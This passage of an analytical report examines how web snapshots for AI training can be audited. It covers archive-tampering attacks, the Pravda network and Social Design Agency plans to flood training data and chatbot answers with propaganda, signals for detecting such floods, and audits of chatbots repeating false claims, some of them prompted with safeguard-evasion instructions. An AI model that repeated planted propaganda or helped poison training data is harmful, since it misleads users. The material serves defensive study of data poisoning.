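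For a text snapshot, the log could hold a single hash that covers every page. The curator hashes each page, hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash is left. Anyone with a full copy can redo the calculation and compare the result with the log. Someone who has only one page from a snapshot of 50 million pages needs about 26 other hashes to confirm that it belongs. Several maintainers had already adopted hashes by the 2024 revision, but this kind of log was still a proposal.

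A public timestamp on that final hash would also prove that the curator added nothing after the cutoff. Web archives were slow to adopt this. Slides from a talk at the Coalition for Networked Information (CNI, 2018) quote a timestamping project that covered every book, film and song in the Internet Archive's collections. The project did not yet cover website snapshots but hoped to add them later.

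### Whether an archived page stays the same

Anyone who chooses a past cutoff depends on copies that somebody else kept. The best-known public collection is the Wayback Machine, run by the Internet Archive, a US non-profit. For many pages no other copy exists. SAN's *More than 340 newspapers block the Wayback Machine* cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38 per cent of web pages from 2013 were no longer online a decade later. Pages that remain online can change without notice. In an example from Internet Archive's *Digital archives* (2024), the New York Times replaced an article's passage about choosing death as a solution to debt. The newspaper kept the original date and added no note, so only the archived versions revealed the edit.

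The Wayback Machine can show a reader something different from what its crawler saved, because a web page consists of many files that the reader's browser reassembles each time. In 2017, Lerner, Kohno and Roesner changed how a 2011 snapshot of reuters.com looked to everyone who opened it, as they describe in *Rewriting History*. The archived page still requested a script from an outside domain that had lapsed. They bought the domain, used it to replace a headline and a picture without altering the stored files, and removed the change once they had confirmed that it worked.

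Files missing from the archive are another weak point. According to Lerner's dissertation, the Wayback Machine replaces a missing file with the capture nearest in date, even if it was made twenty years later. Whoever owns the missing file's address can therefore supply a false version now, and the archive will store it permanently. The Internet Archive responded to the 2017 findings by telling browsers not to load outside files and by showing readers the date of each part of a page.

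Those fixes weren't enough. Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025), in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, tested eight archives using web pages they had made. On seven, including the Wayback Machine, a publisher who had prepared a page in advance could change what its snapshot displayed long after the capture. The exception was Archive.today, which removes everything interactive and keeps only the page's finished appearance. The team notified all eight services in April 2025. Perma.cc, which belongs to Harvard's library, has since released patches, and the Internet Archive has discussed possible remedies with the team.

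A text snapshot can avoid most of these display attacks, because the curator can extract the words from the page's stored files without opening it in a browser. But Kirchner and colleagues also describe tricks that work during capture. A website can recognise an archive's crawler and send it a different page. In their tests, the Wayback Machine's crawlers used only 19 network addresses, and the team had seen them all after saving 21 pages. A page can also hold one text in its code and use a script to show visitors another, so software that ignores scripts would collect words that no reader saw. A curator running a new crawl can fetch a sample of pages again, using an ordinary browser and an unfamiliar network address, and compare the two versions. Old captures can only be compared with another archive's copy.

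Archive.today resisted outside publishers, but its own operator appears to have altered archived pages to discredit a blogger named Jani Patokallio. heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* describes the evidence, which Wikipedia editors uncovered. The altered snapshots included a third party's blog post, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The Signpost reported that Wikipedia deprecated the service on 20 February 2026 and had about 695,000 links to replace. Anyone who had kept hashes of the original captures could have shown that the pages had changed. Without hashes, an auditor needs copies from independent organisations, which may not exist for an obscure page.

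### Publishers leaving the archives

Archives are also losing access to pages. More than 340 local news sites in the United States now limit what the Internet Archive can collect, according to Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (2026). The Week's *The Internet Archive is in danger* cites an earlier count of 241 news sites in nine countries that blocked at least one of the Archive's crawlers. Much of this lost access comes from one company's policy, since SAN puts USA Today Co.'s share of the 340 sites at 80 per cent.

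The publishers mainly worry that AI companies will take their articles from the archive without permission. It isn't clear how often this has happened. No publisher has confirmed a case to Nieman Lab, but The Week quotes Forbes as reporting evidence that developers have used the Wayback Machine to train language models. According to Hackaday's *News Sites Are Blocking Internet Archive Over AI Scraping Fears* (2026), news publishers are generally happy to let paid archives such as ProQuest and LexisNexis hold their work. A curator with a budget could therefore fill some of the gaps, but an outsider would need a subscription to check the result.

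Blocking a crawler prevents new captures, so it leaves more gaps in a 2026 snapshot than in one from 2022. The Guardian lets the crawlers in but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public pages and API, so even an article from 2015 can be archived but unavailable to a curator.

Copying everything else from the Internet Archive isn't simple either, because it limits bulk downloads and its terms allow only scholarship and research, as its staff told Nieman Lab. Most curators will find the Wayback Machine more useful for checking pages collected elsewhere than as their main source.

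The missing newspapers also make flooding easier. Suppose 100 planted pages about a proposed homeless shelter sit among 1,000 genuine ones, making up 9 per cent of the pages on the subject. If local papers block crawlers from 500 of the genuine pages, the planted share rises to 17 per cent with no extra work by the flooder, who wants crawlers to collect the planted pages. A curator should record which sites blocked crawlers and roughly how much they used to publish on each subject, because the curator can't tell from the remaining pages what is missing.

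## Looking for organised floods in web crawls

To find a flood, an auditor has to compare sites with one another and look for signs that one operator is behind many of them. A hash can't reveal one, because every page in a flood is a faithful copy of what its publisher put online. The best-documented case is the pro-Kremlin Pravda network, a group of several hundred automated websites. It has no links to the Russian news outlets called Pravda, according to *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank.

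### How investigators found the network

VIGINUM, the French state agency that tracks foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) describes how investigators started from one site aimed at France, pravda-fr.com. Four sister sites for German, Polish, Spanish and English-speaking readers had the same page code, layout and outgoing links. Another 41 sites, mostly named after Ukrainian towns, used the same browser-tab icon, and their server addresses differed only in the last number. The team requested pravda-fr.com from every address in that range, and one of them served it, which tied the two groups together. The team then used the servers to find 147 more portals with local news for Russian and Ukrainian readers, the oldest from 2013, bringing the total to 193.

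Software copied all of these sites' content from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, translating it where necessary. The translations were poor. One French article turned the surname of the foreign minister, Catherine Colonna, into "the Column". The five Pravda sites published 152,464 articles in less than three months of 2023.

Part two of VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) names TigerWeb, a web developer in Simferopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, as the company that built and ran the sites. VIGINUM suspected that TigerWeb was working for somebody else but couldn't identify the client. DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst also traced the sites to TigerWeb, according to DFRLab's *The Pravda Network*.

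The Pravda network kept growing after it was exposed. *Russian disinformation network Pravda grew bigger in the EU* (2024), from the European Digital Media Observatory, which coordinates fact-checkers, reports that the network had expanded across the European Union within weeks. By early 2025 its five original addresses had become 182, according to the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). Many of those addresses only redirect to others, so the project counts 97 distinct sites. Most are now subdomains of news-pravda.com, and they cover countries, languages, NATO and individual leaders such as Emmanuel Macron. A site for Syria appeared shortly after the Assad government fell. Baltic Sentinel's *The Kremlin Has Infiltrated Western Chatbots, Including ChatGPT* counts at least 46 languages across the network.

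A list of known addresses therefore goes out of date within months, which is a problem for anyone collecting text now. Someone rebuilding the web as of October 2022 can use lists from 2024 and later, and will need them because most of the older portals and some of the wartime ones were already online by October 2022. A cutoff before ChatGPT's release excludes the sites with Pravda in their names but not the ones TigerWeb built earlier.

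### How much it publishes

The figure that most accounts quote, over 3.6 million articles a year, comes from a small sample. The American Sunlight Project picked ten of the 97 sites at random and counted what each published in 48 hours in early 2025. The counts ran from 3 articles on the Guinea-Bissau site to 1,112 on the Serbian-language one, with a mean of 213.4. Scaling up gives

213.4 articles × 97 sites × 182.5 two-day periods ≈ 3.8 million a year

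The project's own two-day total is 20,273, slightly lower than the figure of about 20,700 from this multiplication, and the project reports the result as "more than 3.6 million".

More than half of the sampled articles came from the Serbian site. Without it, the same method gives about 2 million a year. However, the sample missed the busiest sites. The site aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in two days, more than all ten sampled sites together, so the American Sunlight Project thinks its estimate is too low. Its press release uses the more cautious "at least 3 million".

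Later accounts presented this rate as a count. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* and Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) both state that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, but a sample from 2025 can't establish that. CheckFirst and DFRLab did count articles, and DFRLab's *Russia’s Pravda network in numbers* puts their running total at over 3.7 million since the network began, including 257,800 on the main English site.

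The number of different articles is much smaller than either figure. The American Sunlight Project found identical English text at different addresses on the North Korea and Syria sites. Ordinary duplicate removal should catch those copies, but it won't recognise a Polish translation of a German page as a duplicate because it compares word sequences. A single Telegram post translated into 46 languages could leave 46 pages in a cleaned corpus.

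NDR, a German public broadcaster, analysed hundreds of thousands of the German site's articles and found that 80 per cent of the sources were Telegram channels. According to the Czech site Centrum.cz's report of NDR's findings, the German site published over 800,000 articles in the three years from June 2023, or about 730 a day. In June 2026 it averaged about 100 a day, so it has probably slowed. A curator who assumes a constant rate of 3.6 million articles a year would overestimate the flood in some months and underestimate it in others.

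### Whether the network targets AI systems

In 2024, VIGINUM interpreted the network as propaganda aimed at people. It thought the sites used search-engine optimisation, which helps pages rank well in search results, to reach a wide audience. DFRLab's 2025 investigation also suggested that the network was meant to reach a wider audience, and to get around sanctions on Russian state media.

The American Sunlight Project argued in February 2025 that the Pravda sites were most likely written for the crawlers that supply search engines and language models. The US site had only 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. The project found 67 Telegram channels linked from the sites' home pages, and half of them had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search box, scrolling often failed, and pictures overlapped the text. Russian propagandists can build a pleasant website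 when they want readers, as they have for the state broadcaster RT, so the project took these faults as a sign that Pravda's operators weren't trying to attract people.

Each of these facts has a more ordinary explanation. An operation can have few readers because it is bad at attracting them, or because a client pays by the page and never checks. Cheap automation produces clumsy pages. The sites also used to have more visitors. VIGINUM cites an average of about 31,000 visits to each of the five original sites in November 2023. When its investigators searched Google for broad terms such as "France Ukraine", the French site didn't appear among the first results, but it ranked first for some narrow queries about current events. People do make such searches, and TigerWeb sells search-engine optimisation to ordinary businesses.

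The network's history also weakens the AI explanation. The American Sunlight Project notes that the Pravda sites appeared a few months after ChatGPT. But TigerWeb's founder, Yevgeny Shevchenko, had run news portals since at least 2013, and VIGINUM found the same copying and automation across the older sites. He can't have designed that model for chatbots that didn't yet exist, though he or his client could have noticed later that it suited them. Axios reports that John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference of Russian officials in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark shows that the idea was in circulation, but not that TigerWeb acted on it.

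Claims that the network targets language models have grown stronger faster than the evidence has. The American Sunlight Project wrote of "potential LLM grooming" and listed two other motives that could apply at the same time: saturating the web so that people come across the network's claims, and making a claim more believable by showing it to the same person in several places. *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, a later post by the project, still describes the original finding as a theory about the network's apparent intent. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, was firmer in March 2025 and described a deliberate strategy. NDR also concluded that the German articles are primarily for chatbots. DFRLab now holds the strongest view, that the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of certain language models.

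DFRLab states this at the start of an audit published in April 2026, but the audit's new evidence is mostly about where the pages ended up. Only the evidence on how the English site handles crawlers bears on motive. A website can publish a robots.txt file, which specifies which pages crawlers may visit, and a sitemap, which lists its pages so that crawlers don't have to find them link by link. The Pravda site has both, and DFRLab thinks they help explain how so many of its pages reached Common Crawl, but most sites that want visitors from Google have them too.

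Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) argues that data voids can also lead chatbots to repeat the network's claims, so the repetition doesn't settle the question of intent either. "Potential" still seems the better word for Pravda. A curator can leave the question open, because the pages take up the same space in a snapshot whatever the operators intended. Intent matters more for predicting what they will do next. Operators who want to reach training data will study filters and adapt to them, while operators paid by the page probably won't.

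### What reached Common Crawl

Common Crawl has a public index, so anyone can count the pages it has saved from a domain. In November 2024 its entire archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site. A year later it held about 40,000, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*. The site had been publishing since 2023, so much of this increase came from a change in how the crawler behaved. DFRLab thinks the crawler probably began to treat the domain as more valuable.

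Even so, the crawler missed most of the site. DFRLab had earlier counted 257,800 articles on the main English portal, so at most about one in six had reached the archive. A single Common Crawl release contains roughly 2 billion pages, and 40,000 pages would be 0.002 per cent of that. Those pages would matter much more in a data void, such as a small country's dispute with its neighbour in a language with little text online.

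Removing the domain from a crawl doesn't remove everything that came from it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda addresses among the sources of Wikipedia articles and in X's Community Notes, the short corrections users attach to posts. VIGINUM found that an editor had cited two pravda-fr.com articles on a French Wikipedia page about a naval operation in the Red Sea, one day after the page was created. Auditors should therefore search the rest of the snapshot for links to any site they remove.

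DFRLab also tested whether a model had been trained on propaganda found in Common Crawl. It used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that has had pretraining but no post-training, so it continues whatever text it receives. The researchers entered the first sentence of a known article and checked whether the model produced the rest. A long word-for-word continuation is good evidence that the article was in the training data.

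| Material | Found in Common Crawl | Result with Llama 3.1 405B Base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RT article on US "biolabs" in Ukraine, January 2023 | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Almost verbatim |
| Doppelgänger's news site, RRN | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | Not reproduced |
| Glassbridge news pages | Empty shells | Not reproduced |
| Chinese state TV press release on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Almost verbatim |
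| English-language Pravda site | 37 articles in 2024, about 40,000 in 2025 | Too recent to evaluate |

The RT article advanced a false story about American biological laboratories. DFRLab attributes the model's recall to the many copies in Common Crawl. That is plausible, since models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, but other websites also copy RT, and some of those copies may have been in Meta's data. Reciting the article also doesn't show that the model treats its claims as true, since a model can memorise a speech and still answer questions about it sensibly.

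Doppelgänger is a long-running Russian operation that imitates real news outlets. The German foreign ministry describes hundreds of thousands of fake X accounts that spread links to thousands of forged articles. The campaign is plainly aimed at people, yet nearly 10,000 pages from its site RRN reached Common Crawl, so a large presence in a crawl is weak evidence that an operation was targeting AI models. Meta filters and deduplicates its data, so DFRLab is right that a page in Common Crawl may not reach the training data. But Llama's failure to complete RRN articles doesn't show that Meta removed them, because Llama could have trained on every article once or twice and still been unable to recite any.

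Glassbridge is Google's name for a network of Chinese public relations firms that distribute Chinese state media through sites presented as independent. The sites' news pages use a script to load the article after a browser opens the page. Common Crawl's crawler saves the raw page without running scripts, so it collected the layout without the article. An auditor who counted only page addresses would have recorded a flood, even though the saved pages contained almost no text.

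The same sites carry paid press releases as ordinary text, and Llama could complete one of them almost word for word. The release promoted a China Global Television Network documentary on the Iraq War. DFRLab's picture of the release comes from PR Newswire, a commercial distribution service, so Llama may well have learned it there. A later section covers other ways Chinese state media can reach training sets.

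None of these tests can show whether a model has learned anything from Pravda. Llama 3.1's training data ends in December 2023, and eleven months later Common Crawl still had only 37 of the English site's articles. If Llama failed to complete a Pravda article from 2025, that would not be evidence about Meta's filters, because the article didn't exist when Meta collected the data. A proper test needs a large base model with a cutoff in 2025 or later, but companies seldom release base models of that size. Developers could answer the question more easily by searching their own training data for the domain.

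DFRLab nevertheless writes that LLM training data "has already been compromised" and that the Pravda pages will almost certainly skew future models. Its completions support the first claim for RT. The second claim is a forecast, and the RRN result gives reason to doubt that a large number of archived pages is enough to skew a model. DFRLab also cites an experiment in which 250 documents compromised a model, but that experiment planted a different kind of text (described in a later section).

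### The Social Design Agency's plans

The evidence of intent is better for another Russian operation. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported on 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, British and EU sanctions for Kremlin-backed disinformation. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks that would attract search traffic and influence chatbots. An Armenian outlet, Fact Investigation Platform, had reported on some of the documents first. Most of the files carry no agency logo, but European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed the files were genuine.

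According to a planning document about Germany dated 15 January, the operators had already created 200,000 web pages. Each month, they aimed to edit 100 articles for search engines and "train" six AI platforms with edited articles. The document doesn't name the websites, so outsiders can't check the 200,000 figure, and a contractor reporting to a client has good reason to exaggerate. It's also unclear what "train" means. Outsiders can't train a company's model directly, so the operators may have meant getting a chatbot to cite their pages.

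Bloomberg confirmed some of the infrastructure. Old internet address records showed that 42 websites visible in the leaked screenshots had existed, nearly all on one server address in Russia. The reporters also found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia, registered in January. On one of them, someone had copied a Russian Wikipedia page about the Armenian diaspora and removed references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union.

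The agency's written proposal for such a site is dated 14 April, after those three sites went up, and Bloomberg's evidence linking it to them is circumstantial. For example, the proposal called for hosting in Turkey, and the company hosting one of the sites has an office there. The agency promised 5,000 visitors a day within three months. The hosting provider suspended all three sites on 9 June, two days after Armenia's prime minister, whom Russia had been attacking, easily won the country's election. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, doubts that copies of Wikipedia can last without many editors to keep them up to date.

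The documents show that the agency wanted to influence AI systems and set quotas, but Bloomberg doesn't report that any model learned from the agency's pages. Retellings make this less clear. Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, describes reference sites "built specifically to be scraped" into training datasets, whereas the plans Bloomberg describes could work through live search alone. After discussing Pravda, she turns to the agency's files and concludes that Russia's intent "is not in dispute". The files support that conclusion about the agency, but Bloomberg doesn't connect the agency with TigerWeb or Pravda, so they can't establish Pravda's purpose.

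An old copy of Wikipedia with a few altered sentences is a particular danger to a snapshot because duplicate removal may keep the altered page and drop the genuine one. Curators should set their software to prefer Wikipedia's own copy.

### Signs of a flood and their false alarms

Signs of shared ownership exposed Pravda. Much of this evidence, such as page templates, icons and outgoing links, is in the stored pages, so an auditor can look for it years later. To check server addresses, the auditor also needs historical records like the ones Bloomberg used.

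Many innocent sites also share an owner or a developer. TigerWeb built websites for restaurants, sports clubs and medical businesses, so a search for its work would return those too. Newspaper chains look even more suspicious because they run dozens of local titles on one template. Some of TigerWeb's own portals are hard to classify. VIGINUM found that the older ones mostly carried harmless local news, mixed with praise for the Russian security services. Shared ownership is a good reason to treat a group of sites as one publisher, but not to delete them.

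Translated copies are another sign. To find them, an auditor can use a multilingual embedding model, which turns each page into a list of numbers so that pages with similar meanings get similar lists, whatever their language. The usual measure of closeness between two lists a and b is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which is near 1 when the pages mean almost the same thing. Translation errors help as well. The American Sunlight Project found "BRIKS" for BRICS, the group of emerging economies, across many Pravda sites, because the software had carried over the Russian spelling.

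Some of the most widely translated texts are also the most important to include in a record of human values, such as scripture, papal letters and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. News agencies also sell the same story to papers in many countries. The Pravda network differs in that one operator publishes all the versions, so the auditor should check who published each version of a text before treating the versions as a flood.

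Sudden bursts can show up in domain registrations or in publishing. TigerWeb registered 25 sites on 2 December 2013, less than three minutes apart, as protests grew in Ukraine. On 29 November 2018 it registered 30 in a few minutes. The network's later move to subdomains hides this sign, because a registration lookup on any subdomain returns the date of the parent domain. For publishing, an auditor can compare the number of new pages on a topic each week, x, with its usual mean m and standard deviation s:

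z = (x − m) / s

Suppose the auditor watches 1,000 topics for a year and investigates every week in which z exceeds 3. If the counts follow a normal distribution, about 70 of the 52,000 weekly results will be false alarms by chance. Real events will add many more. A court ruling on abortion, for example, would cause a huge spike in pages on the topic, almost all of them sincere. Changes in crawling also cause false alarms. English Pravda pages in Common Crawl rose about a thousandfold in a year, partly because the crawler visited more often, so the auditor should use publication dates where they exist. A burst just before an announced cutoff is more suspicious, but honest campaigners may also try to publish before the deadline.

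The last sign is a large number of pages with very few readers. In January 2025, the American Sunlight Project measured the US Pravda site publishing at a rate of about 54,000 articles a month. The site had received 955 visits the month before, which works out to more than 50 new articles per visit. The retired nurse in the earlier example may also have few readers, but she has only a handful of pages, so the useful measure is the ratio of pages to readers. But a town's archive of council minutes, a digitised newspaper or a site in a minority language can also have many pages and few readers. Filtering on readership alone would bias the snapshot towards popular opinions. It would also miss any flood whose operator pays for fake visits, and traffic figures for a past cutoff may no longer exist.

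Because every sign is sometimes wrong, auditors have to combine several. Suppose one domain in 1,000 belongs to a flood, and each sign independently flags 90 per cent of flood domains and 5 per cent of the others. Fewer than 2 per cent of the domains flagged by a single sign would then belong to a flood. The share rises to about 24 per cent if auditors require two signs, and to 85 per cent if they require three.

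Those figures hold only if the errors are independent, and often they aren't. If a newspaper chain launches 20 local sites in a week, the sites will have shared ownership, a burst of registrations and, at first, many pages with few readers. Somebody has to read a sample from each flagged group before the curator acts on it.

Pravda is also an easy case, because its operators copied from known sources and put their sites on neighbouring servers. A campaign to change the record on assisted dying could have a language model write each essay from scratch, spread the sites over many hosts and publish slowly for three years. Only one of the four signs, the ratio of pages to readers, might still reveal it.

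## What tests of chatbots show about training data

A flood that an auditor can't detect in a crawl might still affect the answers of models trained on it. Several organisations have tested chatbots on claims from Russian propaganda. Most of these tests can't show that the propaganda reached training data, because a chatbot can also pick up a claim through retrieval or from the question itself. Even so, other writers often cite the results as evidence that it did.

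Suppose someone asks a chatbot "Why did the mayor cancel the parade?" when the parade went ahead. The chatbot may make up a plausible reason because the question implies that the parade was cancelled, even if there was no false report about it in the training data or in any web pages the chatbot retrieved. The answer is evidence about the text that developers collected, and so about what a snapshot of the same web might contain, only if the answer came from pretraining.

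The text supplied to a model while it answers can matter a great deal. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) urges caution about using commercial chatbots to check political claims, even with web search, but finds that they already do well when given a curated database of fact-checks. An audit of a chatbot with search on therefore partly tests the pages its search returns.

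### NewsGuard's 33 per cent

The most widely cited figure comes from NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread, with three prompts for each claim. One prompt was neutral, one assumed that the claim was true, and one imitated a propagandist seeking help to spread it, in some cases with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55 per cent of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22 per cent and did neither in 18.22 per cent. NewsGuard counted an answer as a repetition if it repeated the claim with only a note of caution. It withheld the results for each chatbot, and its text gives no breakdown by type of prompt, so readers can't tell how many repetitions came from the propagandist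 prompts.

The percentages work out to 151 repetitions. Only 56 answers linked to Pravda articles containing false claims, so at least 95 of the repetitions did not include such a link. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources, which could explain some of the 95. The others may have come from the Russian outlets that Pravda copies, from training, or from the wording of the prompt.

When a chatbot did link to Pravda, it probably found the site through live search. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025 for a story that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. The audit came out in early March, far too soon for a developer to have released a model trained on that article. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites that month and began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. Microsoft could have done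 that by changing which sites Copilot's search returned, without retraining the model.

NewsGuard wrote that Pravda was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", which fits this evidence, but its report also describes the network as saturating training data. Later authors have used NewsGuard's one-third figure as if it were about training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from its training data, and cites the figure in explaining why. NewsGuard's audit can't show what the model would have learned from those domains, though removing them may still be sensible.

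### Data voids or manipulation

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues argue in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) that chatbots cite Pravda because they find little else on certain subjects. On 22 April 2025 the team put 13 questions in English to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They ran four sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard's audit. Three were about well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and five were about details that appear only in pro-Kremlin sources, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Every question was neutral and asked for a yes or no. For example, the team asked whether Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Trump's social network, while NewsGuard had asked why he banned it.

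Only 21 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim, and 34 (8 per cent) linked to a Pravda site. No answers to the questions about famous claims linked to Pravda. The team reasons that successful grooming would have produced links across every kind of question, whereas a data void would produce them only where reputable sources are missing. Pravda also copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and the team would expect an operator aiming at data voids to be more selective.

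This supports the data-void explanation, but not firmly enough to rule out manipulation, as the paper's subtitle does. Floods are most effective in data voids, so a successful one would produce much the same pattern of links as an accidental gap. Alyukov and colleagues concede that a campaign could target particular gaps. NewsGuard's side also accepts that gaps matter. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025), by a co-author of the NewsGuard audit, describes how propaganda exploits them.

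The false answers and the Pravda links also came mostly from different chatbots. Based on the paper's rates, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers but never linked to Pravda, while Copilot gave 28 of the 34 links and at most seven of the false answers. Gemini's errors could have come from training, other websites or invention. Alyukov and colleagues think invention is unlikely because they saw no made-up web addresses and several chatbots got the same questions wrong. Chatbots trained on similar text could also make the same errors, so the shared errors don't rule out training.

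### Tests built on gaps, and one built on an election

The Global Disinformation Index deliberately drew its questions from data voids, using claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. It reported in October 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70 per cent of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71 per cent. An answer counted as repeating a claim even if it attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 per cent of the answers that repeated it and Mistral in 48 per cent, or about 20 and 34 per cent of all 128 answers.

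Asking the same question repeatedly gave inconsistent answers. When the researchers asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, its answers ranged from reporting no evidence to stating it as fact. The results of an audit that records only one answer per question will include a lot of this random variation.

The same researchers also blocked 191 suspect sites from Claude's search and compared 34 pairs of answers. The sites turned up in 30 of the answers without the block and in one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim barely differed (10 against 13, too few to show an effect either way). Perhaps other websites carried the same claims, or Claude took them from the questions. Training is an unlikely source for the newest claims, such as the capture of Volnoye, which Russian state media first reported in July 2026.

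The largest audit is *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a report for the NATO-accredited communications research centre in Riga. It covers 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI Search and Google's AI Overviews. In Russian, 34.6 per cent of answers cited a source that a hostile state owns or influences, compared with 9.8 per cent in English and 4.0 per cent in Latvian. The answers were generally factual, so these percentages are not rates of falsehood.

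Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues blame the way the assistants select sources more than any coordinated interference. Exposure to hostile sources didn't rise as the election approached. Russian-language answers about Sweden's election cited such sources 20.9 per cent of the time. In the Latvian study, the Pravda network supplied 1 per cent of the hostile citations, and most of the others led to state media and institutions that operate openly.

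These results fit poorly with the data-void explanation, because hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. One possible explanation is that a topic can be well documented in Latvian while Russian state outlets dominate the Russian-language search results. Curators should therefore check for data voids in each language separately.

### How the choice of questions sets the rate

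Russian state-attributed sources can appear in the same chatbots' answers at very different rates depending on how an auditor words the question. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, tested this for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit that studies extremism and disinformation. He wrote a neutral, a biased and a malicious question on each of five topics related to the war in Ukraine and put them to four chatbots in five languages. The sources appeared in 11 per cent of answers to the neutral questions, 18 per cent of answers to the biased ones and 24 per cent of answers to the malicious ones. The rates differed little between the five languages, but these did not include Russian.

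Two audits from the summer of 2026 used narrower sets of claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard of six chatbots on 15 recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims, with a neutral and a leading question for each but no malicious one. The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than ordinary search engines. A search counted as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the claim uncritically. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports a study by the British think tank Demos, which used 50 lurid claims from a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group.

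| Audit | Questions | Languages | What counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 Pravda claims; neutral, leading and malicious | English in the published examples | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 neutral questions, from famous to obscure | English | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15 on the war; neutral, biased and malicious | Five, without Russian | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
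| NPR | 15 recent claims; neutral and leading | English | Failing to debunk clearly | About 25% |
| Nilsson-Julien, on Demos | 50 claims from one sanctioned site | English, German, French | Endorsing the claim or treating it as legitimate | 16.6% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Claims with little mainstream coverage | English in the published examples | Repeating the claim, even if flagged | 70% and 71% |
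| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | A national election | Russian, English, Latvian | Citing a hostile-state source | 34.6%, 9.8%, 4.0% |

An audit's overall rate is a weighted average:

reported rate = sum over question types of (share of questions of that type × rate for that type)

The percentages an audit reports depend on which questions and chatbots the auditor chooses. In Alyukov and colleagues' data, no answers to questions about famous claims linked to Pravda, but 12.5 per cent of answers to the five narrower questions matched to pro-Kremlin stories did. Copilot linked to Pravda in 28 of its 80 answers to the narrower questions, or 35 per cent, while ChatGPT never did.

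NewsGuard's own monthly tests vary in the same way. Its *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives a failure rate of 25 per cent, down from 40 per cent in June. The models are unlikely to have improved that much in a month, but the news had changed. The *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) attributes the high June rate to a surge of breaking stories, including the war between Israel and Iran.

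Refusals complicate comparisons over longer periods. According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), chatbots repeated false claims in 18 per cent of answers in August 2024 and 35 per cent in August 2025. Non-responses fell from 31 per cent to zero over the same year, so debunks must also have risen, from 51 to 65 per cent. Among answers that took a position, the false share rose from 26 to 35 per cent, a much smaller increase than the title suggests. NewsGuard attributes the change to chatbots adopting live search, which is plausible, but the models and the claims tested had also changed.

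The rates in the table do not measure how much propaganda ordinary users see. Estimating that would require data on which questions people ask and how often they ask them, which AI companies hold.

### Half a million answers a month

The American Sunlight Project tried to estimate exposure without that information. It calculates that chatbot users in the European Union receive at least 504,060 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine each month. For each country, it multiplies

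population × share of people who use chatbots for news × Ukraine's share of searches × prompts per visit × 0.18

The share of news users comes from a Reuters survey, Ukraine's share from Google Trends, and the number of prompts per visit from a Nielsen Norman Group study. The 0.18 is the overall rate from the ISD audit.

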